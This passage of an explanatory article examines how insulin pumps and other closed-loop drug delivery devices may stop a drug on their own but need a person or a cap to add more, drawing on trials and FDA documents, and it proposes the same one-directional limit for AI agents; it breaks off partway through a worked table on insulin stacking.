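# Limiting autonomous AI authority to actions that move toward safer states

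## Why a machine may be trusted to stop but not to add

Some medical machines change a patient's dose without waiting for a doctor, a nurse or the patient. Insulin pumps do this for people with diabetes, and engineers have built similar machines for sedation, oxygen and blood pressure. Designers have often let the machine reduce or stop the drug on its own but required confirmation, a deliberate act by a person, for an increase. Other designs also let the machine raise the dose, but only up to a cap, a fixed limit on how much, how fast or how long it may act without confirmation.

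A one-directional limit lets a machine act alone only when the action moves toward the safer state, and requires a person for the opposite move. The safer state is whatever condition those responsible have agreed in advance carries less risk, for a stated time and a stated patient or system. The same rule might suit AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. Whoever puts an agent to work on accounts or records must decide what it may do alone. Medicine has longer experience with this problem. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, counted more than fifty years of research on automatic insulin delivery alone.

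### The closed loop

A closed-loop medical device measures something in the patient and automatically adjusts treatment based on that measurement. A home thermostat works the same way. A thermometer reads the room's temperature, the thermostat compares it with the setting and turns the furnace on or off, and the room's new temperature becomes the next reading. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists the four corresponding parts of the medical system: a sensor, a control algorithm, an actuator that delivers the treatment (often a pump), and the patient.

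Meals, exercise, illness and other drugs all change a patient's blood glucose, and the same dose of insulin can act differently in two people or in one person on two days. The control loop is also slow. Bequette and colleagues put the lag of a glucose sensor behind the blood at 5 to 10 minutes, with another 5 to 10 minutes for filtering and similar delays, and even rapid-acting insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect. An algorithm that adds insulin is therefore acting on a reading up to 20 minutes old, and the dose will not have its full effect for more than an hour.

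A furnace can add heat but cannot remove it, so when the room gets too hot, the only remedy is to switch the furnace off and wait. An insulin pump likewise can withhold insulin but cannot retrieve what it has already delivered.

### What the three drugs do

Insulin lowers blood glucose by moving it into muscle and fat and by slowing the liver's production of it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, coma and death. Rapid-acting insulin peaks in the blood 30 to 90 minutes after injection under the skin, according to the FDA prescribing label for one such product, *HUMALOG (insulin lispro) injection*. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which does most of its harm over the long term, but a failed pump can quickly lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

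Propofol is an intravenous drug for sedation and general anesthesia, and a full dose usually brings unconsciousness within 40 seconds. An overdose depresses breathing and circulation. FDA's *DIPRIVAN (propofol injectable emulsion)*, the label for a brand of the drug, calls for stopping it immediately and ventilating the patient. Too small a dose leaves the patient lightly sedated or waking up, with a stress response to the surgery.

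Opioids such as morphine and fentanyl relieve pain, but they also act on the part of the brain that regulates breathing, so an overdose can kill; naloxone reverses the effect if given in time, according to the World Health Organization fact sheet *Opioid overdose* (2025). Morphine injected into a vein takes about 30 minutes to reach its maximum effect on the brain, according to NDCList's *FDA Label for Morphine Sulfate*. Too low a dose leaves the patient in pain, and cutting the dose suddenly can cause withdrawal in someone who has taken opioids regularly.

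### Four kinds of limit

A rule that the machine may only turn the drug down is a limit on direction. Designers can also limit size (how large or small the dose may be), rate (how quickly it may change) and duration (how long the machine may go on doing something). Clinicians who give propofol by hand already work under guidance of all four kinds, as the drug's label shows.

| Kind of limit | Guidance to clinicians in the propofol label |
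|---|---|
| Direction | In sedation for a procedure, keep lowering the infusion unless the patient shows signs of light sedation |
| Size | In intensive care, do not exceed 4 mg per kg of body weight per hour unless the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Rate | In intensive care, raise the infusion in steps of 5 to 10 micrograms per kg per minute, and wait at least 5 minutes between steps |
| Duration | Begin sedation for a procedure with 3 to 5 minutes at a higher rate, then drop to a maintenance rate |

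Real devices combine limits because each one leaves some risks uncovered. A pump that may only stop insulin cannot overdose anyone by its own action, but it would eventually do serious harm if it never restarted, so it also needs a limit on how long it can stop delivery. The review *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* (2017) contrasts pumps that only guard against low glucose with closed-loop systems that both raise and lower insulin on their own. The closed-loop systems have no limit on direction, so their safety depends on limits on size and rate.

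Modest doses can add up to a large one, so limiting the size of each dose may not be enough. The FDA advises manufacturers to consider upper and lower limits on delivery, and also a limit on the total over time that includes whatever the patient has received but not yet responded to. For example, a patient still in pain ten minutes after a morphine injection may seem to need another, but the first will take about twenty more minutes to reach its full effect. A machine that responded only to current pain would keep adding doses before the earlier ones had taken full effect.

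Delivering less is sometimes the dangerous move, as with oxygen during anesthesia. One example in the FDA guidance is an anesthesia machine that should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

### The arithmetic of a needless stop

Suppose a device picks up a sign of danger, such as falling glucose or slowing breath, and the sign may be false. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if the drug keeps running and the danger is real, and *C* the cost of stopping for no reason. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping costs something only when the alarm was false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, on the simplifying assumption that a stop prevents the harm completely. Acting alone pays when

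*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *p* = 0.1, *H* = 100 and *C* = 5, in any unit of harm, doing nothing causes an average harm of 10 and stopping causes 4.5, so the machine should stop, even though nine in ten such alarms are false. If *C* is 20 instead, stopping causes an average harm of 18, more than the 10 from doing nothing, so the machine should leave the drug running and ask a person.

Solving for *p* gives the level of suspicion above which stopping becomes the better choice, *C*/(*C* + *H*). That is just under 5% in the first case and about 17% in the second. Doctors have used the same rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed it for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit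 of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula with different letters, and with treatment in place of stopping. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) gives two examples. A doctor may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but wants to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

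The same rule requires much more confidence to add insulin than to stop it. Suppose that leaving a moderately high glucose alone for a few hours does 5 units of harm, and that an unneeded dose of insulin does 100. The machine should then add insulin only if it is more than 95% likely that the patient needs it. A likelihood of 95% is therefore not quite enough to add insulin, although a 5% suspicion is enough to stop it with the same sensor and algorithm.

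Although these numbers are invented, their order is realistic. Bequette and colleagues list the much higher short-term risk of low glucose among the basic difficulties of automatic insulin control, and their figures for typical doses also support this order. Background insulin may run at 1 unit an hour, while a large meal can require 15 units within five minutes. Stopping background insulin by mistake for an hour therefore withholds about one unit, which the pump can supply later, but a mistaken meal dose delivers fifteen hours' worth of background insulin that the pump cannot remove.

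The inequality overstates the case for letting the machine stop the drug alone, because it compares stopping only with doing nothing. The device could also keep the drug running and call someone. If that person answers in time with probability *r*, the expected harm from asking is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, or 10(1 − *r*) with the numbers above. The expected harm from stopping is 4.5, so asking is better when *r* is above 55%. The case for letting a machine stop a drug alone therefore depends partly on how slowly people respond, and it is weaker at a well-staffed bedside than in a bedroom at 3 a.m. A device can also stop first and then sound an alarm, which lowers *C* because a person who comes can cut a needless stop short.

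### Four assumptions

All of this holds only if people agree which state is safer, the sensor's readings are accurate, someone or something can undo the stop in time, and a person responds afterward.

Agreement about which state is safer often holds in fewer situations than it seems to. High glucose is a safer error than low glucose overnight, but not over the long term. Less propofol is safer for a patient who is breathing unaided. For patients on a ventilator in intensive care, FDA tells clinicians to avoid stopping the drug abruptly, and one of the main dangers of an overdose is smaller because a machine is already moving air in and out of the lungs. People also weigh the same harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to their formula for how heavily a patient counts the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In the worked example, *C* rises from 5 to 20 for a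 patient who minds a needless stop four times as much as another patient does, and that alone changes the right answer from "stop" to "ask".

When a sleeper rolls onto a glucose sensor and presses on it for ten minutes or more, the readings fall even though blood glucose has not changed, and a control algorithm may cut off insulin that the sleeper needs. When the pressure lifts, the readings rise quickly. According to Bequette and colleagues, an algorithm can mistake that rise for a meal and deliver too much insulin. They describe a detection method that caught about 88% of these events over 1,125 nights of use outside the hospital.

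Allowing an insulin pump to stop delivery but not add insulin limits the harm a bad sensor reading can cause, though it does not make the sensor more accurate. If the sensor reads too low, the pump may stop insulin needlessly. If the sensor reads too high, the pump fails to help, but the sleeping user is no worse off than with an ordinary pump. A pump that may add insulin could respond to the same high reading by causing the overdose it is meant to prevent.

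How quickly a stop can be undone depends on the drug. Propofol acts within a minute or two of a restart. Insulin is much slower. After a pump resumes, the new insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, and glucose may go on rising in the meantime. People who use pumps also have less leeway than people who inject. FDA advises that a pump malfunction can lead "rapidly" to ketoacidosis, and it requires every pump user to have training in injection and a backup supply of insulin. A stop that nobody notices has much the same effect as a malfunction. *C* therefore grows with the length of the stop, and an inequality that favors stopping for an hour may not favor stopping until morning.

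Even when a machine stops a drug correctly and on time, the patient may need further treatment. Someone with severe hypoglycemia may need glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose) or intravenous glucose, and someone with too much propofol may need artificial ventilation. Yet Bequette and colleagues list people's unreliable response to alarms as one of the continuing problems with automatic insulin delivery. Opioids leave less margin for error. Pfizer warns in its prescribing text for morphine that slowed breathing may lead to respiratory arrest and death unless someone recognizes and treats it immediately. A pump that stops morphine when breathing slows prevents the next dose, but the last dose may not have reached its full effect, and the patient needs someone to give naloxone or help them breathe.

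## Insulin pumps that may stop delivery but not add to it

An insulin pump sends rapid-acting insulin through a thin tube under the skin. It delivers a slow, continuous background flow, plus a larger dose whenever the wearer requests one, usually before a meal. On an ordinary pump, a person sets both. In 2009, the device maker Medtronic began selling the Paradigm Veo outside the United States. This pump could also stop insulin by itself when a glucose sensor gave a low reading, but it could not deliver more than the wearer had programmed. Medtronic brought the same feature to the US in 2013 with the MiniMed 530G.

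The pump stops delivery automatically to protect wearers who cannot respond to a low-glucose alarm, for example because they are asleep or unconscious. Low glucose that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures, according to the 2011 review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

### Threshold suspend

Threshold suspend stops insulin when measured glucose falls to a set level. On the 530G, the wearer chooses that level, between 60 and 90 mg/dL. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin and sends the pump a reading every five minutes. If a reading is at or below the chosen level, the pump sounds an alarm and a siren. What happens next depends on the wearer, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) for the 530G.

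| What the wearer does | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops insulin for two hours, then delivers it for four hours whatever the sensor reads |
| Accepts the stop | Stops insulin for two hours, then delivers it until the next low reading, which can trigger another stop after as little as five minutes |
| Cancels the stop | Keeps delivering insulin, but sounds the alarm again if glucose is still low after 5 to 60 minutes (the wearer sets the interval) |

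The wearer can also end a stop at any time during the two hours.

Under these rules, an unattended pump can withhold insulin for at most 8 hours in 24, or a third of the background supply, with four hours of delivery after each two-hour stop. A wearer who keeps accepting stops has much less protection, because the pump then delivers for only five minutes between two-hour stops and withholds 96% of the background insulin for as long as the sensor reads low. That makes sense if the wearer has checked their glucose and knows it is low, but a half-asleep wearer may press the button to silence the siren without checking. FDA warns that repeated stops raise the risk of ketoacidosis, especially if the first was a mistake.

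Even a correct stop works slowly, because insulin that is already under the skin goes on acting. In a home trial of the feature, 1,438 nighttime stops ran for the full two hours and had usable sensor data. Average glucose around those stops was as follows:

| Time from the start of the stop | Average sensor glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| One hour before | 109 |
| Start | 66 |
| One hour after | 70 |
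| Two hours after (insulin resumes) | 93 |
| Three hours after | 145 |
| Four hours after | 169 |
| Five hours after | 174 |

Glucose hardly moved for the first hour, then kept rising for about three hours after insulin delivery resumed. Food may have caused some of that rise, since the investigators did not know whether participants had eaten. Because of this delay, FDA approved the feature only as a backup for someone who cannot respond to the alarm, not as a way to prevent or treat low glucose.

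### Predictive suspend

Predictive suspend is meant to gain time by stopping insulin when a forecast shows glucose falling too low. On Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, on sale outside the US since 2015, the wearer sets a low limit between 50 and 90 mg/dL. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) reports that the pump stops insulin when the current reading is no more than 70 mg/dL above that limit and the forecast for 30 minutes ahead is no more than 20 mg/dL above it. If the low limit is 61, the pump stops when the sensor reads 131 or less and the forecast is 81 or less.

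Suppose the sensor reads 125 and glucose is falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute. At that rate, it will reach 80 in 30 minutes. Both conditions hold, so the pump stops insulin, even though 125 is a healthy reading. If glucose is falling by only 1 mg/dL a minute, the forecast is 95 and the pump keeps delivering insulin. If the sensor reads 140 and glucose is falling by 2.5 mg/dL a minute, the forecast is 65, but the pump keeps delivering insulin because the current reading is above 131.

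The straight-line forecast in this example is a simplification, because glucose rarely falls at a constant rate for half an hour. Designers have tried several ways of predicting it. One commercial system, Tandem's Basal-IQ, uses a straight line. It stops insulin when the forecast for the next 30 minutes drops below 80 or the current reading is below 70, according to *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*. Bruce Buckingham's research group tested five forecasting methods side by side in a clinic, and only the straight line contributed little to the alarms. The group later settled on a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate with each new reading and allows for sensor noise.

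The 640G restarts insulin automatically when the stop has lasted at least 30 minutes, glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above the low limit, and the level forecast for 30 minutes later is at least 40 mg/dL above that limit. For example, with a limit of 61 mg/dL, a reading of 84 that is rising by 0.6 a minute gives a forecast of 102, just over the required 101, so insulin resumes if the stop has lasted 30 minutes. The wearer can restart it sooner. If insulin has not resumed either way after two hours, the pump restarts it and delivers for four hours regardless of the sensor, as the older pumps do. Basal-IQ restarts insulin as soon as glucose begins to rise, so its stops can be as short as five minutes.

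A longer forecast gives earlier warning but also more false alarms. Buckingham's group first tested a 70-minute forecast in people's homes. Low glucose occurred on 19% of nights with the system on and 26% of nights with it off, but average morning glucose rose from 125 to 158 mg/dL. The group then cut the forecast to 30 minutes and restarted insulin as soon as glucose began to rise. Lows occurred on 16% of nights instead of 30%, and average morning glucose was only 11 mg/dL higher than on control nights. The second version prevented lows at least as well and raised morning glucose much less, but the group changed several rules at once, so the shorter forecast alone may not explain the difference.

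### What the trials measured

A glucose sensor with alarms helps people avoid low blood sugar even if the pump never stops by itself. To measure what the automatic stop adds, a trial has to give everyone a pump and a sensor and turn the stop on for only some of them, or only some of the time. Most of the main trials did this.

The first ASPIRE trial, published in 2012, took place in clinics. Fifty people with type 1 diabetes fasted overnight and then exercised until their glucose fell to 85 mg/dL or less. They did this with the stop feature on and with it off, in random order. Staff measured glucose in blood samples with a laboratory analyzer. Low glucose lasted 139 minutes on average with the feature on and 171 minutes with it off. The lowest glucose level was only 2 mg/dL higher with the feature on, at 59.5 compared with 57.6. Staff ended any session in which glucose fell below 50, and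 the analysis left those sessions out, so the result does not cover the deepest lows.

The benefit in that trial also depended on the order of the sessions. In the first sessions, lows were 66 minutes shorter with the feature on, but after participants switched over, there was no significant difference. This may be because one low can weaken the body's defenses against the next, but the investigators did not measure the hormones involved.

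*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports the second ASPIRE trial, which followed 247 people with a history of low glucose at night for three months at home. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to a pump with threshold suspend and 126 to a sister model without it, and everyone wore the same sensor. The main measure combined how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL with how long it stayed there, so an hour at 10 mg/dL below the threshold counts as 600. The average nighttime low scored 980 with the feature and 1,568 without it, a reduction of 37.5%. Nighttime lows were also about a third less frequent with the feature.

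Four people in the control group had an episode of severe low blood sugar, meaning one that caused a seizure or coma or required medical help, and nobody in the threshold-suspend group did. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because if the feature made no difference, all four would still have been in the control group about one time in fifteen.

Average glucose barely changed, as measured by glycated hemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects glucose over about three months. HbA1c stayed flat with the feature and fell by 0.04 percentage points without it. No one in either group had ketoacidosis. Bergenstal and colleagues concluded that the feature reduced lows without any apparent loss of glucose control. Medtronic paid for the trial and employed some of them.

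FDA read the same data more skeptically. It agreed that the trial had met both main goals, but not that it had shown the feature to be harmless to overall glucose control. The trial required use of the feature only at night, and three months was too short to show its full effect on HbA1c. The agency also pointed to ketones, an early warning of ketoacidosis. These acids build up when the body lacks insulin and burns fat instead. Morning urine tests found at least a small amount of ketones 1.9% of the time with the feature and 1.1% without it. Blood ketones were above 0.6 mmol/L in 8.8% of tests with the feature and 7.0% without it.

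The most alarming ketone figure is the least reliable. When participants had nausea, vomiting or abdominal pain, their blood ketones averaged 0.65 mmol/L with the feature and 0.13 without it. But the average without the feature comes from only three measurements, and 15 of the 24 measurements with it came from one person with gallstones. The urine tests are better evidence because there were thousands of them, and they suggest that the feature raises ketones slightly. The FDA also noted that clinics did not always run the blood tests needed to diagnose ketoacidosis when someone had symptoms, so the trial could have missed mild cases.

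Another weakness is that the same sensor triggered each stop and measured the main outcome. Some of the low readings in the trial were probably sensor errors, and Bergenstal and colleagues had no second measurement to identify them, so FDA refused to treat fewer low sensor readings as proof of less hypoglycemia.

### Trials of predictive suspend

Four later trials tested pumps that stop insulin when low blood sugar is forecast. Vettoretti and Facchinetti describe a 42-night home trial of the Buckingham group's algorithm, which ran on a laptop beside the bed. Forlenza and colleagues tested Basal-IQ in the PROLOG trial. Abraham and colleagues followed young people who used a Medtronic system for six months, and Bosi and colleagues ran the SMILE trial in adults at high risk of severe low blood sugar.

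| Trial | Comparison | Low glucose | High or average glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42-night trial (2014), 45 adolescents and adults | Same people, nights with the stop on or off | 21% of nights had a reading below 60 mg/dL, against 33% | 27% of mornings above 180 mg/dL, against 21% |
| PROLOG (2018), 103 children and adults | Same people, three weeks with the stop on and three with it off | 2.6% of time below 70 mg/dL, against 3.2% | Average of 159 mg/dL in both periods |
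| Six-month trial (2018), 154 young people | Pump and sensor, with or without the stop | Time below 63 mg/dL fell from 2.8% to 1.4%, against 3.0% to 2.6% | HbA1c of 7.8%, against 7.6% (not a significant difference) |
| SMILE (2019), 153 adults | Pump with sensor and stop, against pump alone | 4.1 episodes a week at or below 55 mg/dL, against 14.4 | No significant difference in HbA1c |

SMILE has the most impressive result but provides the least evidence about automatic stopping. Its control group checked glucose by fingerstick and had no continuous sensor to guide treatment, so the trial measured the combined effect of the sensor, the alarms and the automatic stop. In an earlier six-month trial of threshold suspend in people who could not feel their lows coming, moderate and severe lows fell from about 130 to 28 per 100 patient-months, but the comparison group also had no sensor.

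PROLOG and the 42-night trial isolate the effect of stopping delivery much better, because the same people used the same equipment with the feature on and off. PROLOG's improvement of 0.6 percentage points amounts to about nine fewer minutes of low glucose a day. The 42-night trial found a larger effect, but participants also woke with high glucose more often. That increase was greater in a parallel group of 11- to 14-year-olds, who woke with glucose above 180 mg/dL after 42% of nights with the system on and 32% with it off. Morning ketones did not rise significantly.

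The systematic review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* (2023) identified eleven studies of threshold and predictive suspend with 1,130 participants, ten of them randomized. Device makers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more. The overall finding of fewer episodes of low blood sugar is consistent enough that funding is unlikely to explain it. The trials are much less informative about rare harms such as ketoacidosis, because most involved no more than a few hundred people for a few weeks or months.

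It is less clear whether stopping insulin prevents the deepest lows. In the ASPIRE home trial, time below 50 mg/dL at night fell by more than half. A later randomized trial of the 640G in children and adolescents found fewer lows below 65 mg/dL but no significant change in the number below 50. The size of the doses may explain this, since a two-hour stop withholds only about 2 units of background insulin, too little to offset a mistaken 15-unit meal dose. In a computer simulation, virtual patients took a meal dose and then skipped the meal. An algorithm that cut background insulin based on a forecast prevented 32 of 90 lows, and one that responded only to measured glucose prevented none. With added advice to eat 15 grams of carbohydrate, the virtual patients avoided almost all of the lows.

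People also ended many of the stops themselves. In the ASPIRE home trial, 43% of nighttime stops lasted less than five minutes, and only about 20% ran for the full two hours. In data that wearers of the Veo and the 530G uploaded from their own pumps, about half of all stops were over within five minutes. With the 640G, wearers ended about a third of stops by hand and the pump ended 55% by itself. The good safety record therefore comes from pumps whose wearers were often awake and correcting them, and it may not hold for a pump that nobody is watching.

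### When the sensor reads too low

The case for letting a pump stop insulin delivery on its own depends on a needless stop doing little harm. The 2011 review noted early worries that false low readings would lead to high glucose, though by then researchers had reported only mild rebounds. It is harder to assume little harm when a false low reading lasts for hours or days, because the pump may stop delivery repeatedly.

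In a small analysis of 24 people who used threshold suspend, the pump repeatedly withheld insulin when glucose was probably already high. On 14 occasions, it stopped delivery for a full two hours more than once in the same night. The average reading the next morning was 112 mg/dL on the sensor, which looks fine, but 239 on a fingerstick meter. The investigators blamed errors in calibrating the sensor.

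A much larger sensor failure came to light on November 24, 2025, when Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving readings below the wearer's true glucose. The recall covered about three million sensors in the United States, as well as batches sold abroad. Abbott told people to check their sensor's serial number, stop using any affected sensor immediately and request a free replacement. The FDA issued an early alert on December 2 and placed the recall in its most serious class on February 4, 2026. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

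The FDA says the danger comes from people trusting the readings and making wrong treatment decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping or delaying insulin. Its notice does not link any of the deaths or injuries to a pump that stopped insulin automatically. The notice includes instructions for people who use the sensors with a connected insulin delivery device, so the same fault could affect a pump's insulin delivery.

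Suppose a wearer's true glucose is 200 mg/dL but the sensor reads 65, and the pump is set to stop at 70. The pump stops insulin for two hours. If nobody responds, it resumes delivery for four hours, then stops again because the reading is still low. At a background rate of 1 unit an hour, the wearer misses 8 of the day's 24 units. If the wearer keeps accepting the stops, they miss about 23 units. Forecasting glucose from the sensor's readings does not help, because the forecast will also be wrong.

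The wearer's mistakes could matter more than the pump's. Someone who sees a reading of 65 may eat sugar and put off the next meal dose. Skipping one 15-unit dose withholds nearly as much insulin as two days of unattended stops. The two errors can happen together because the pump and the wearer use the same sensor. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a 2025 Italian expert statement, warns of this "double treatment" even when the low is real, because a woman who eats fast-acting carbohydrate while the pump is still withholding insulin is more likely to have her glucose rebound too high. It advises her to restart the insulin as soon as her glucose is back to normal.

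A pump holds only rapid-acting insulin, so if delivery stops completely, the wearer has no long-acting insulin to fall back on and ketoacidosis can follow within hours. The trials suggest that a single two-hour stop is normally too short to be dangerous. The danger grows if the stops repeat, if the wearer is ill, or if a blocked tube keeps insulin from reaching the wearer when the pump restarts.

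### Keeping a stop short

The two-hour limit is the most basic protection against a needless stop, but it depends on software that can fail. During the ASPIRE home trial, 15 stops ran longer than they should have. Eleven overran by less than ten minutes, but four, all in the same participant, lasted between 4.7 and 6.8 hours. The participant was not harmed, and the FDA reports that the cause was later fixed.

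Designers added the four hours of forced delivery to prevent ketoacidosis. During that time the pump does not respond to its sensor, so it could deliver insulin to someone whose glucose is low. In the home trial, when a full two-hour stop ended at night, a third of sensor readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours later only 4% were, while 26% were above 200. Restarting was usually the right choice, at least in people who could still wake up and eat. A pump with a one-directional limit must therefore still be allowed to restart insulin without the user's approval. This is safe because the pump returns to the background rate the person has already set and goes no higher.

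Some false sensor readings can be recognized by their pattern. After its first home study, Buckingham's group blocked the pump from stopping insulin delivery when the sensor read above 230 mg/dL, or when glucose appeared to drop by 40 mg/dL or more between consecutive readings, a sign that the sleeper may be lying on the sensor. This kind of check catches sudden errors but would probably miss a sensor that consistently reads too low, because the pattern of its readings looks normal.

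A fingerstick can catch that error because it measures the blood directly with a separate device. Medtronic's 530G relied on this check. *Important Message to Patients* tells wearers always to do a fingerstick before making a treatment decision, and the pump was not recommended for anyone unwilling to test at least four times a day. Participants in the ASPIRE home trial averaged more than five tests a day. The Libre 3, by contrast, is meant to replace routine fingersticks. After the recall, Abbott advised people to use a meter when the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations, but this relies on the wearer noticing that something is wrong. Better sensors have spared people many fingersticks, but they have also removed a check that used to happen several times a day even when nobody suspected an error.

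Alarms are least useful when the sensor is wrong. The low-glucose alarm sounds when the pump stops, so a wearer who is awake can check their glucose and cancel the stop, but people often sleep through alarms at night. A high-glucose alarm that relies on the same sensor will not sound while the readings are falsely low, so the wearer may get no warning that the stop is harming them. Only a separate measurement, such as a fingerstick or a ketone test, can detect that harm.

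Even with an accurate sensor, a pump that may stop insulin but not add it cannot correct the high glucose that often follows a stop. The wearer has to notice it and take more insulin, or wait for the pump's background insulin to bring it down. Medtronic's newer MiniMed 780G, which can also add insulin automatically, still has both threshold and predictive suspend, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for that pump.

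## Insulin pumps that may add insulin up to a cap

Since 2016, manufacturers have also sold pumps that may add insulin on their own, and they have extended that authority in stages. The earliest could add insulin only by raising the slow background flow. Later pumps could also give correction doses, single doses to bring down high glucose. Most of these systems are hybrid closed loops, meaning the wearer still has to announce meals, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate. A fully closed loop needs neither meal announcements nor doses from the user. The first systems that make announcements optional won approval in Europe in 2025 and in the United States in December of that year.

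### Raising the background flow

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first hybrid closed loop on the market. The FDA approved it on September 28, 2016, according to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*. Its algorithm recalculated the background insulin flow every five minutes, aiming for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. For any larger dose, the wearer had to enter the amount of carbohydrate and a blood glucose reading.

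Background insulin is the easiest kind to hand over to a machine because it flows slowly. If the normal rate is 1 unit an hour, doubling it for an hour adds only one unit, and the algorithm can adjust the rate twelve times in that hour. Two pumps on sale in the US still add insulin only by raising the background rate, according to a July comparison by ADCES (2026), an association of diabetes educators. The Omnipod 5 may go up to four times its own estimate of the wearer's background rate. The twiist may go up to a maximum rate programmed into the pump, and the recommended setting is five times the wearer's highest normal rate. At four times a rate of 1 unit an hour, a pump delivers 3 extra units every hour, so a limit on rate alone still permits a serious overdose if the error lasts.

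The main study of the 670G followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents for three months and compared their glucose with what it had been before. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents. Nobody had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention people receive in a trial. Threshold suspend, a more cautious feature, had gone through a randomized home trial with twice as many people.

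### Correction doses

Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ took the next step. It was the first hybrid closed loop to give correction doses automatically, Citeline's *Tandem Wins FDA Clearance On First Stand-Alone Glycemic Controller* reported when FDA authorized it in December 2019. The software runs on Tandem's t:slim X2 pump and forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ Technology User Guide* (2022) gives the forecasts, in mg/dL, at which the pump acts:

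| Action | Normal | Sleep setting | Exercise setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop background insulin | 70 or below | 70 or below | 80 or below |
| Reduce background insulin | 112.5 or below | 112.5 or below | 140 or below |
| Raise background insulin | 160 or above | 120 or above | 160 or above |
| Give a correction dose | 180 or above | Never | 180 or above |

In the sleep setting, the pump targets a tighter blood sugar range but can only adjust the background flow of insulin. It is not allowed to give correction doses. During the day, it gives correction doses without a sound or vibration. The wearer does not have to approve a dose, but can see it on the screen and cancel it partway through.

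For each correction, the pump aims for 110 mg/dL but gives only 60% of the insulin it calculates is needed to get there, according to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*. A correction can never exceed 6 units. The pump also waits at least 60 minutes after any earlier dose, whether automatic or requested by the wearer, before giving a correction.

Suppose an adult uses 50 units of insulin a day, has a forecast glucose of 230 mg/dL, and has no earlier insulin still acting. A common starting rule, included in Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor Optimizer*, estimates how far one unit lowers glucose by dividing 1,700 by the daily total, which gives 34 mg/dL here.

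1. The gap between the forecast and the target is 230 − 110 = 120 mg/dL.
2. The full correction is 120 ÷ 34 = 3.53 units.
3. The pump gives 60% of that, or 2.12 units.
4. That dose should lower glucose by 72 mg/dL, to 158.

Giving 60% of the full dose leaves glucose above the target, but it protects the wearer if the sensor reads too high. The full dose of 3.53 units would push glucose below 70 mg/dL if the true level were less than 190, so a sensor error of just over 40 mg/dL would cause a low. The reduced dose of 2.12 units would cause a low only if the true level were less than 142, an error of more than 88. The reduced dose therefore more than doubles the sensor error that the wearer can tolerate, but it corrects high glucose more slowly.

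The 6-unit limit protects some people much more than others. It takes effect only when the forecast exceeds 450 mg/dL for the adult in the example, and above 280 mg/dL for someone who uses 100 units a day. For a child who uses 10 units a day, the smallest amount the 2022 version allows, one unit lowers glucose by about 170 mg/dL, so a 6-unit correction would be catastrophic. The fixed limit never takes effect for that child, who is protected by the parts of the calculation that scale with daily insulin.

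Control-IQ also limits total insulin over time. If the pump has delivered half the wearer's daily insulin within two hours, counting background insulin and every kind of dose, and the two-hour total stays that high for 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops delivery for at least five minutes and sounds an alert. For the adult who uses 50 units a day, the limit is 25 units, enough in principle to lower glucose by 850 mg/dL. It would therefore catch a fault that caused uncontrolled delivery, but not an ordinary overdose. The limit has to be this high because it also covers the doses the wearer requests for meals, and a large meal can require 15 units.

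Wearers can also get around a cap. ADCES warns users of Medtronic's newer 780G not to enter "fake carbs", meaning food they have not eaten, to get more insulin. The pump treats the false entry as a meal the wearer has confirmed and gives a meal dose. The limits on automatic corrections then do nothing to prevent low blood sugar.

### Insulin on board

Insulin on board is insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet taken effect. Ignoring it leads to what clinicians call stacking, the same error as in the morphine example.

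Control-IQ counts every dose over a fixed five-hour period, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two diabetes societies. It also counts any difference between the background insulin delivered and the programmed rate. If the programmed rate is 1 unit an hour, an hour at 2 units adds one unit to the count, and an hour with the background flow off subtracts one.

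Suppose that a faulty sensor keeps the forecast at 230 for the adult in the example, however much insulin the pump gives. Assume for simplicity that each dose wears off evenly over five hours, that the pump subtracts insulin on board before taking 60%, and that the background rate does not change. The hourly corrections would then be:

| Time | Insulin on board (units) | Correction (units) |
|---|---|---|
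| Start | 0 | 2.12 |
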